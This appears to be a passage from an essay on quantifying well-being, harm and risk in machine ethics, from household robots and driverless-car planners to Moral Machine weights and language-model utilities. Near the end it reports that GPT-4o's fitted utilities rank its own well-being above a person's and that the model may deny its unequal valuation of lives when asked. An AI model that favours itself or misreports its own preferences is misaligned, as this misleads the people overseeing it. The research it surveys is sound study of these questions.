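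Adapted preferences are harder to correct. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who, like the fox in the fable, stop wanting what they can't have. A patient who has been ill for twenty years may honestly say that the disease no longer bothers them. More information won't change this, because the patient isn't wrong about any fact. If the program accepts this answer, the people whom the hospital has neglected longest will have the weakest claim to a cure. But adaptation doesn't always distort preferences. Someone who loses their hearing may build a life that they value as much as the old one, and a program that discounted their preferences would overrule them without good reason. A designer needs some standard of well-being other than preference to tell these cases apart.

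### Health and lives

One such standard is health, meaning how well someone's body works, whatever they feel or want. *The Utilibot Project* (Cloos, 2005) sketches a household robot, the Utilibot, that would use a health score. The first version has a single user, who wears a sensor that transmits heart rhythm, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. The robot would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter, choosing its actions by their expected effect on the user's health. For example, it would mop when the user was least likely to walk across the wet floor. If the readings suggested a medical emergency, it would call for help.

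The Utilibot's utilities run from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs. Cloos treats a body temperature of 108°F (42.2°C) or more as fatal, scoring −1,000, and suggests −800 for a high fever of 104°F (40°C). Cloos thought the scale avoided arbitrariness because facts such as the best blood pressure for a person are biological. Biology may fix the ends of the scale, but it doesn't fix the points in between. Hardly anyone with a high fever would accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of death and a 10 per cent chance of perfect health, but the robot maximises expected utility, so it rates that gamble as exactly as bad as a fever scored at −800 (0.9 × −1,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = −800).

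Vital signs also leave out much of a person's well-being, so a lonely user with excellent blood pressure still gets a high score. Cloos planned a second version that would measure pleasure and pain, and a third that would approximate happiness. The third would also include another person in the calculation, because much of people's happiness depends on their relationships.

Counting lives is simpler because the designer has to score only one kind of event. HERA does this in life-and-death dilemmas. If only deaths are at stake, any negative score for a death will work. The size of the score matters when the system has to compare a death with something else.

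*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident on each trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit. A quick arrival is worth 1, a slower one 0.9 and a death −1,000,000. The expected utility is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so the car should slow down. This holds only if a death scores below about −200,000. At −100,000, for example, the expected utilities are 0.9 and 0.85, so the car should drive at the limit.

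In the example, most people want the car to drive at the speed limit even after hearing the figures. Beckers and colleagues' explanation is that people treat tiny, familiar risks as zero. A program could do the same by replacing each probability with a weight. But people's weights can be badly wrong. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overweighted the risk of another attack, and deaths went up. A program that copied their weights would also have advised them to drive.

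### Causing harm and failing to benefit

Two options can lead to the same number of deaths and still differ in how much harm they cause. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both have an 80 per cent survival rate, so a program that scores only deaths can't choose between them. According to the paper, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Everyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway, whereas Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it.

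This way of thinking follows the counterfactual comparative account, probably the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. It holds that an action harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A standard difficulty is the omission problem. If Alice keeps her golf clubs, and Bob would have been happier if she had given them to him, the account taken literally implies that she harmed him. Intuitively, she only failed to benefit him.

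Richens and colleagues answer that harm is always relative to a default action, or baseline. If the default is that Alice keeps her clubs, keeping them does no harm. But if Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and keeping them harms him. A passer-by with no duty of care who doesn't treat a dying patient has failed to benefit the patient, but a doctor who was supposed to give Treatment 1 and did nothing has harmed the patient.

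This gives sensible answers, but only because someone has already decided what Alice owes Bob and what the doctor owes the patient. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to the user of the definition and compare it to choosing a control group in a drug trial.

In the hospital example, a program told to minimise harm would make a different recommendation depending on the default. Using the pleasure scores, if the default is to leave the patients ill, giving the drug does 10 points of harm and withholding it does none, so the program would withhold it. If the drug is already the standard treatment, and therefore the default, giving it does no harm and withholding it does 180 points, so the program would give it. The outcomes of giving or withholding the drug are the same in both cases.

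Comparing an action with a default isn't always enough to identify harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would be no better off without Alice's theft, yet she surely harmed him. Richens and colleagues handle this with "path-specific" harm, which counts only some of the causal routes from the action to the outcome. They hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so that she steals nothing, and ask what Bob would have had if Alice had left him alone.

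The same method gives the wrong answer when Alice shoots Bob because it is the only way to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. Alice acts in order to change what Eve does, so that effect should count. The two cases can have the same causal structure, so the causal model can't determine which paths to count.

### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action a, taken in circumstances x and leading to outcome y, as

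h = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)), over all outcomes y\*

Here ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the affected person's utility, which describes their preferences. For each y\*, the formula takes the amount by which the person would have been better off and multiplies it by the probability that y\* would have happened, given what did happen. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so cases in which the person would have been worse off do not cancel the harm. Those cases count towards a separate figure for benefit. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

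For the two treatments, survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the default is no treatment. The expected harm of Treatment 2 is the probability that it kills a patient who would otherwise have recovered, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0. The program maximises U − λh, where λ is its "harm aversion". With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7. In the hospital example, with no drug as the default, the program would still give the drug unless λ were above 17.

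The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption in the paper's causal model that patients who are allergic to Treatment 2 are as likely as anyone else to recover untreated. If all the allergic patients would have died anyway, Treatment 2 does no harm, and if all of them would have recovered, the harm is 0.2. A trial could not distinguish these cases, because it would find 80 per cent survival in each and no patient can both take the treatment and go without it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot settle such a counterfactual, though it is possible to calculate an upper limit on the harm.

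Aversion to harm differs from ordinary aversion to risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, cancel it and give back the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. An assistant that penalises variance resizes or cancels the investment and never makes the trade, even though it would leave Alice better off whatever the market did. An assistant with enough harm aversion makes the trade.

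The paper also applies the method to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 milligrams a day. With a dose of zero as the default, a harm aversion of 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3. Some dose below 19.3 milligrams would cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the average effect by only 2 per cent. The calculation counts harm only when a patient's symptoms would have improved more without the drug, so it leaves out side effects that the symptom score misses.

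### Harm compared with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues had already given a yes-or-no definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022). *Quantifying Harm* turns it into an amount. Their baseline is a default utility d, a level of well-being that the person can reasonably expect. If an action causes outcome o, and an alternative would have led to o′, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

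The calculation covers every alternative and keeps the largest result. In the paper's example, Alice has a $100 restaurant bill, and a 20 per cent tip is customary. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so d is 0.2. Alice has only $5 in cash and no other way to tip. If she leaves all of it, she does the waiter no harm, because she couldn't have tipped more. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. With $30 in her wallet, the same $1 tip would do 0.19 of harm, and any tip of $20 or more would do none.

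This definition gives quite different figures for the two treatments when being cured is the default. The paper reports those figures, and the same method gives 0.46 for leaving patients untreated.

| Option | Survival rate | Harm, Richens and colleagues | Harm, Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.20 |

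The 0.16 for Treatment 1 comes from comparing it with every alternative, which counts the patients who die after Treatment 1 but would have lived with Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues would call Treatment 1 less beneficial for these patients, not harmful, because it never does worse than no treatment. They think people normally talk about the harms of medicines this way, but accept that comparing a treatment with every alternative may suit a doctor who can tell which treatment will work for each patient.

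The figures for Treatment 2 differ because the two teams disagree about causation. Half of the patients it kills would have died of the disease anyway. Richens and colleagues don't count these deaths as harm from the treatment, because the patients would not have lived without it. Beckers and colleagues say that the treatment caused these deaths, and so harmed the patients, because it killed them before the disease could.

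Beckers and colleagues also object to making "no treatment" the default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. This is a good objection to a program that only minimises harm. But with the combined score U − λh, Treatment 2 scores higher than no treatment (0.8 − 0.1λ against 0.5) when λ is below 3.

In reply, Richens and colleagues offer cases that a default utility seems to get wrong. In one, Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding a golf club. Alice, who owes him nothing, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Bob's default must be higher than his utility after the robbery, or Eve would not have harmed him. But then Alice harmed him too, since giving him the clubs would have prevented the robbery. In another, a thief takes Bob's money and a colleague gives him the same amount. Bob is back at his default, so by this measure the theft did no harm.

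Richens and colleagues treat benefit as the mirror image of harm, while Beckers and colleagues allow for a range of outcomes that are neither, such as a child receiving a birthday present that costs the expected $15 to $20.

Choosing a default utility takes as much moral judgement as choosing a default action. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, surgery would restore a patient's full health (worth 1) but carries a small risk p of death (worth 0), while medication keeps the patient stable at 0.5. If the default is full health, medication does 0.5 of harm and surgery does an expected p, so surgery is better when p is below 0.5. If the patient has become used to life on medication, Beckers and colleagues suggest a default of 0.5. Medication then does no harm and surgery does an expected 0.5p, so the program ranks medication first. This respects a patient who is content with the medication,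 but it makes the definition of harm depend on preferences that have adapted to poorer health.

They also use defaults to deal with the case of taking one person's organs to save five. They write that if the default is everyone's current state of health, taking the organs harms the healthy person and leaving him alone harms no one. Their formula gives this result only if the default for the five patients is no better than death. If being ill but alive is worth more than a fifth of the healthy person's utility, letting the five die does more harm in total than killing him. Beckers and colleagues suggest an alternative analysis that penalizes concentrating harm on a small group, which would avoid this result by changing how the harms are combined.

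### Risk as probability times harm

It is rarely certain whether an autonomous vehicle will hit anyone, so its software has to work with risks. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023) defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner it describes is meant for ordinary driving, such as deciding how much room to leave a cyclist, as well as for emergencies.

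At each time step the planner generates many possible paths for the vehicle and estimates the risk that each path poses to every road user. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the others will go and how uncertain each prediction is. The harm comes from a statistical model fitted to a database of American crashes. It starts with the change in speed that a collision would cause. For road user A, hit by B, this is

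Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian who is standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. A second formula converts Δv into a number between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

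The coefficients c₀ and c₁ come from the crash data, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle or person is hit. The model treats people inside vehicles separately from pedestrians and cyclists.

The authors exclude age, gender and quality of life, and decline to say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But H is the probability of an injury at or above a fixed severity, so a death counts the same as a serious injury that heals, which is itself a judgement about how they compare.

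The planner discards any path whose risk is above a maximum acceptable level, unless no other path is available. If overtaking a cyclist would be too risky, for instance, the vehicle stays behind. Among the remaining paths it picks the one with the lowest cost, which combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination. The risk part of the cost has four components:

- The Bayes principle uses the average risk over all road users.
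- The equality principle uses the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin principle uses the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- The responsibility principle gives less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

Suppose nobody is to blame and the greatest possible harm is the same on every path. One path gives the vehicle's passengers a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, so with equal weights the total is 0.07. A path that gives both a risk of 0.035 has a total of 0.035, so the planner prefers it, accepting slightly more risk overall for a fairer distribution, as its designers intended. But a path that gives both a risk of 0.05 has a total of 0.05, so the planner also prefers that path to the first, although it is worse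 for the passengers and no better for the cyclist. Philosophers call this levelling down. Giving equality less than half the weight of the average would prevent it.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the other road users did not react to the vehicle.

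Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison focused on the 100 highest. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone. The ethical planner left the vehicle with about the same risk as the selfish one did, but it put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the vehicle. The simulated accidents are a better test, because each planner's risk figures come from the same model that the ethical planner uses to choose its path. In those accidents, the ethical and selfish planners did about the same amount of harm to other road users. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

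In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich, where the team worked, announced plans to test the software on a research vehicle (TUM, 2023). Until then, the university had validated it only in simulation. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) replaced the equal weights with weights from a survey.

Later work suggests that protecting others may require passengers to give up less safety than one might expect. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes EthicAR, a system that learns to drive by trial and error under a limit on the risk to all road users. Its ethical mode lowered total risk, and also exposed the vehicle itself to less risk than a selfish mode that considered only the vehicle's safety. One likely reason is that a collision usually endangers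 both parties, so avoiding dangerous situations early protects both.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) presents a planner that can minimise risk from the perspective of any road user, and finds that the risk others face generally differs from the automated vehicle's own. The vehicle therefore can't use its own risk as a measure of theirs.

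## Where the numbers come from: users, designers, surveys and language models

Crash records can give a planner the probability that a collision will seriously injure a cyclist. They don't show how many serious injuries are as bad as one death, or whether a passenger should count for more than a pedestrian. A calculating system also needs numbers for those comparisons, which it can get from its user, its designer, a survey of other people's choices or a language model. The source it uses determines who in effect makes the moral decision.

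### Users and designers

JEREMY takes its numbers from the user. Even an honest user can get the wrong verdict by rounding to the program's five levels. In the hospital example, the visit scored 1.1 and the concert 0.2. Suppose the friend's pleasure at a visit is really 1.5 instead of 2, the visitor's discomfort is 1.5 instead of 1, and the friend's displeasure at the concert is 0.5 instead of 1. Each answer is off by only half a level, but with the corrected figures the visit scores 0.45 and the concert 0.6. Still, the user sees the result and can reconsider, so the decision stays with someone who knows the people involved.

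A designer sets the numbers in advance, for people they will never meet. Cloos scored a high fever at −800, and every future owner of a Utilibot would have been given that number, along with the trade-off it implies between fever and death. A designer's numbers usually suit the cases the designer had in mind and go wrong in others, and the program then repeats the same error for every user. But the numbers are in the code, where other people can find them and object to them.

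*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) concludes that the people who build advanced AI systems and design their utility functions must take ethical responsibility for them. It adds that utilities can express any ethical system that ranks all possible histories of the world completely and without cycles, including a system made of rules. A designer who picks the numbers therefore picks the ethical theory. The book answers the complaint that numbers put a price on human life by saying that the values belong to whole histories, not to separate people and objects. But anyone can still work out a price from those values. If two histories have equal utility and differ only in that one contains an extra death and the other costs ten million dollars, the implied price of that death is ten million dollars.

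### The weights behind Moral Machine answers

A designer who would rather not choose the numbers can try to infer them from other people's choices. Each visitor to the Moral Machine website sees 13 scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and decides whether the car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups can contain any mixture of 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a female doctor, an elderly man, a girl and a dog. Each group may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally. In one scenario, staying on course kills three elderly pedestrians who are crossing on a red light, and swerving kills the car's passengers, a child and two adults.

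Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to recover the values behind such answers. Their model describes each outcome by 24 counts, which cover the characters it spares and facts such as how many of them are crossing on red. It then translates these counts into 18 more abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor counts once under "female" and once under "doctor", so an answer about her is also evidence of how the respondent weighs other women and other doctors. The utility of an outcome is

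u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₈f₁₈

Each f is the count for one feature among those spared, and each w is the weight that the respondent gives to that feature. The difference between the two utilities determines how likely the respondent is to make the car swerve:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(stay) − u(swerve)))

If the utilities are equal, the probability is 0.5. An invented respondent might have weights of 0.9 for a child, 0.6 for an adult, 0.3 for an old person and −0.2 for anyone crossing on red. In the scenario above, swerving spares the pedestrians, who are worth 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.3. Staying on course spares the passengers, who are worth 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.1. This respondent would choose to swerve about 14 per cent of the time.

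This is Gips's weighted sum again, with weights for kinds of people instead of individuals. Because it is a plain sum, it can't represent a respondent who blames adults but not children for crossing on red, unless somebody adds a feature for that combination.

Thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights. Kim and colleagues therefore treat each respondent as a member of a group, such as a country, and assume that members' weights scatter around the group's average in a bell curve:

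wᵢ ~ Normal(w_group, Σ)

Here wᵢ is respondent i's set of weights. Σ records how much group members differ on each feature and which weights tend to vary together. Someone who gives infants a high weight probably gives pregnant women a high weight too, so an answer about one shifts the estimate for the other. The model is hierarchical because it estimates the individual and group weights together from the same answers. It is Bayesian because it starts from a prior assumption that the group's weights are around zero and revises it using the answers.

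A simplified case with a single weight shows the effect. Suppose the group's average is 0.5, with a variance of 0.25. One member's answers suggest a weight of 1.5, but there are so few of them that this estimate has an error variance of 0.75. Averaging the two figures, each weighted by one over its variance, gives 0.75, which is much closer to the group's average than to the person's own answers. More answers would move the estimate towards 1.5. The method is statistically sensible, but if a machine acts on the estimate, people with unusual values lose part of their say to the rest of a group that a researcher has defined.

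Kim and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model to 1,287 answers from 99 people in Denmark and found clear differences between individuals. They then tested its predictions on samples of 4 to 128 people, drawn from 10,000 respondents around the world. The model learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared it with a model that used the same weights on characters for everybody, a model that used the same weights on abstract features for everybody, and a model fitted to each person separately. The hierarchical model's accuracy kept rising as the sample grew, and it improved relative to all three. The model fitted to each person separately did not improve with a larger sample, because it made no use of other people's answers.

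In 22,451 answers from 1,727 people in the United States, respondents took longer when the model put the probability of swerving close to 0.5. The estimated utilities therefore seem to track how hard people find a dilemma, although the model had no access to response times. This test and the earlier ones all used answers from the same website, so they don't show that the weights apply to other moral problems. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) later used machine learning to help build another model of Moral Machine answers, intended to be accurate but still simple enough to explain people's decisions.

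### Voting with averaged weights

Kim and colleagues left open how to turn many people's weights into one decision. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, had already proposed a method, meant for a vehicle that has run out of technical and legal solutions. It has four steps:

1. Ask people to choose between pairs of outcomes. The team used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine respondents, whom it calls voters.
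2. Estimate a separate set of weights for each voter, covering 23 features of an outcome.
3. Average the weights over all the voters.
4. In an emergency, use the averaged weights to work out how the voters would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule.

In step 2, the probability that a voter prefers option x to option z is Φ(β · (x − z)). Here x and z are the options' lists of features, β is the voter's list of weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any difference in utility into a probability between 0 and 1.

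Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, under this model, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. In step 4, the car can therefore replace the vote with a utility calculation, adding up the weighted features of each option and picking the highest total.

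Averaging voters' weights can change which option wins. Suppose two voters favour option A by 1 unit of utility and a third favours option B by 3. The average favours B. But the model predicts that the first two would each choose A 84 per cent of the time and the third almost never would. That averages 56 per cent, so A would win a vote. The team measured this kind of error on 3,000 test dilemmas by comparing the averaged weights with a slower method that samples rankings from the separate voter models. The two methods picked the same winner in 98.2 per cent of cases with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten.

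Both methods start from the same estimated voters, so these percentages measure how good the shortcut is, not whether the car would do what 1.3 million people want, which nobody knows. In a simulation with artificial voters, whose true weights the researchers knew, the estimates produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92.4 per cent with 100. Moral Machine voters gave about 14 answers each. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average, and they mention the group model of Kim and colleagues as a remedy. They also report better data from a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. Its voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted the voters' choices with roughly 90 per cent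 accuracy.

Designers still have a large influence on both Moral Machine models. They chose to include gender, fitness and social status in the scenarios and to leave out probabilities and degrees of injury. A car therefore can't use the weights to choose between a small risk of death for one person and a certain broken leg for another.

People can also read too much into the size of the weights. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise a kidney exchange study for using the probability that people prefer one type of patient to another as a measure of how much society gains by treating each. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient isn't necessarily worth nine times as much. Nearly everyone would take eleven dollars over ten, even though eleven is worth only 10% more. The same caution applies to the Moral Machine weights, since they also come from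 how reliably people chose one outcome over another.

### Can a survey make an action right?

Even perfectly accurate weights would only be facts about what people chose. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, warn that designers who take such facts as moral guidance commit the naturalistic fallacy, which is to derive what ought to be purely from what is. Their simplest example is inferring "dishonesty is ethical" from "few people are honest". A designer could avoid the fallacy by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but Kim et al. find that premise unacceptable because most people cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

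They apply the point to the Moral Machine by imagining a culture that values members of an ethnic minority less than other people. A car built on that culture's preferences would share the bias. The designers can answer that their scenarios never mention ethnicity, but leaving it out was an ethical choice they made before anyone had answered a question. The resulting weights neither describe the culture accurately nor rest on any moral assessment of it.

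One reply is to claim only to summarize people's preferences. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker accept that such a summary involves no fallacy, and much of the work on the hierarchical model is psychology of this kind. But people who install the weights in a car can't give this reply, because they are using the weights to decide how the car should act.

A utilitarian who says that acting on the weights is right because it maximises utility is using "utility" in two senses. For Bentham, utility was something good in itself, such as pleasure. In a model fitted to choices, it is whatever number reproduces the choices, including those that come from prejudice. A preference utilitarian has a stronger case, since the weights do come from preferences. But the Moral Machine records only what onlookers prefer to happen to strangers. It leaves out the preferences of the people on the crossing, who presumably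 want to live whatever their age or profession.

Noothigattu and colleagues argue instead that, because ethicists have disagreed about the true principles for centuries, a machine that has to act should use an "approximation as agreed upon by society", a phrase they take from research on fairness in machine learning. This assumes, roughly, that a fair combination of people's views should settle a question when no principle does. That moral premise doesn't come from the survey, so there is no fallacy, but it needs its own defence. The Moral Machine is also a poor example of a fair procedure. Its respondents were whoever visited the website, some may have given the questions little thought, and the site was originally built to study how people judge. The premise suits the food charity much better, because its voters knew the work and had a stake in the result.

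Survey answers might also be evidence of what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that a system built from many people's views could be morally better than any one person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. Averaging can cancel mistakes that point in different directions, but it does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker would use surveys only to establish facts. Independently justified principles would state what has to be true for an action to be right, and observation would be used to check whether it is true. For example, if a principle allowed a car to expose people only to risks they had accepted, a survey could show which risks those were. Surveys are suited to this task, but the proposed principles, which concern generalisation, utility and autonomy, are also open to dispute, and disagreement about principles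 led Noothigattu and colleagues to turn to voting.

### Learning pleasantness from ranked pairs

Unlike the Moral Machine models, which work only with the features on their list, a language model can take any situation described in words. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict common moral judgements. One of its five parts covers utilitarianism. Paid online workers wrote pairs of short scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it, taking the viewpoint of a typical American. Other workers ranked them again, and the researchers removed pairs with substantial disagreement, leaving about 23,000. In one pair, eating an apple that turns out to be sour is ranked as more pleasant than eating a sour laundry detergent capsule.

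The language model reads one scenario at a time and outputs a single number, its utility U. If s₁ is the more pleasant scenario of a pair, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The hierarchical model uses the same function σ to turn utilities into choices. The loss is 0.13 when the better scenario scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every utility would not change the loss.

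A model's score is the percentage of new pairs that its utilities put in the right order, and guessing gives 50 per cent. In 2020 the best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, scored 81.9 per cent on the ordinary test and 67.4 per cent on a harder one from which the researchers had removed examples with superficial clues. GPT-3, which was given a few examples but had no special training, scored 73.7 and 64.8 per cent. These models are now several generations old.

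Hendrycks and colleagues found stranger faults in the utilities assigned by the language model RoBERTa-large than its test scores suggest. The model gave "My cup is half full" a utility of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a utility of −1.7. It rated winning $100,000 at 15.2 but winning $101,000 at 14.9. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth higher than being in a severe car accident.

The training data may explain some of this. In the published examples, the two scenarios of a pair are nearly identical, such as learning of a cancer diagnosis on one's birthday or on one's wedding day. The loss compares scenarios only within a pair, so the training never directly compares a lottery win with a car accident, and the model has to extrapolate a common scale. The workers judged how pleasant each scenario was for the person in it, so the data don't show when one person's gain makes up for another's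 loss. The researchers chose to treat these judgments of pleasantness as utility, and adding the numbers across people is a further moral decision.

### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between outcomes and looked for utilities that fitted the answers. They used no human rankings, but the approach has the same basic form as the earlier ones.

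| Work | Who chose | What they compared | Curve from utility to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Website visitors | Two groups of crash victims | Logistic |
| Noothigattu and colleagues | Website visitors | Two groups of crash victims | Normal |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Paid workers | Two experiences of one person | Logistic |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Language models | Two states of the world | Normal |

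The team tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. For each pair, the prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers generally repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which reflects how much its utility fluctuates from answer to answer, and chose the values that best fitted this formula:

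P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were cyclic, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting, and did so more accurately for larger models.

To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of people in each outcome and fitted a curve for each group X:

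U(N people in X) = a ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of people in one group whose utility equals that of one person in another. If a is the same for both groups, the rate is exp((b₂ − b₁) / a), where b₁ belongs to the group that counts for less. Using this method, the team calculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. Its choices also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly whether it ranks one country's people above another's, it may answer no.

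Because of the logarithm, going from one life to two adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. For a utilitarian who counts every life equally, each additional life would add the same utility, so GPT-4o's fitted utilities depart from utilitarianism even within one country. The exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap between the two values of b, which magnifies small errors. With a equal to 1, a gap of 2.0 gives a rate of 7.4, 2.3 gives 10, and 2.6 gives 13.5.

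A forced choice also produces an answer when the model has no preference. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as an expression of indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit better. This supports their interpretation, but the fit would also improve if the models just had a habit of picking one letter.

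### What later tests found

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities changed little when they translated the questions, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions in unrelated software logs. But none of these checks gave the model a different task in which the choice mattered. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The order of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about 25 to one or four to one.

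A single sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect on a model's choices. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, gave models choices such as saving five young people or six old ones, and added a short cue in favour of one group, typically a statement that the user or people in a survey preferred to save that group. The cues moved the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 when the questions were simply repeated. Of the statistically significant shifts, 17.7 per cent went against the cue. Results can also be unstable when the prompt stays the same. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that GPT-4o's rate of utilitarian answers to a trolley problem fell from 30 to 14 per cent in nine days.

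A designer might use a language model more modestly, to estimate what a particular person wants. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such estimates agree with one another. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the second for the first. This test is stricter than checking whether a model ranks outcomes consistently, and a program that adds utilities needs the sizes of the differences to be right. The paper concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

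Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that models choose consistently. Utilities fitted to seven newer models predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work was judged the best. Work done for a high-utility outcome beat work done for a low-utility one only 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Work done under a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. So the utilities describe how models answer one kind of question and may not drive what they do elsewhere. However, Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions. For a program that asks a language model for numbers and adds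 them up, the gap between the model's choices and its behaviour matters less than the instability, because the program would use the numbers either way.

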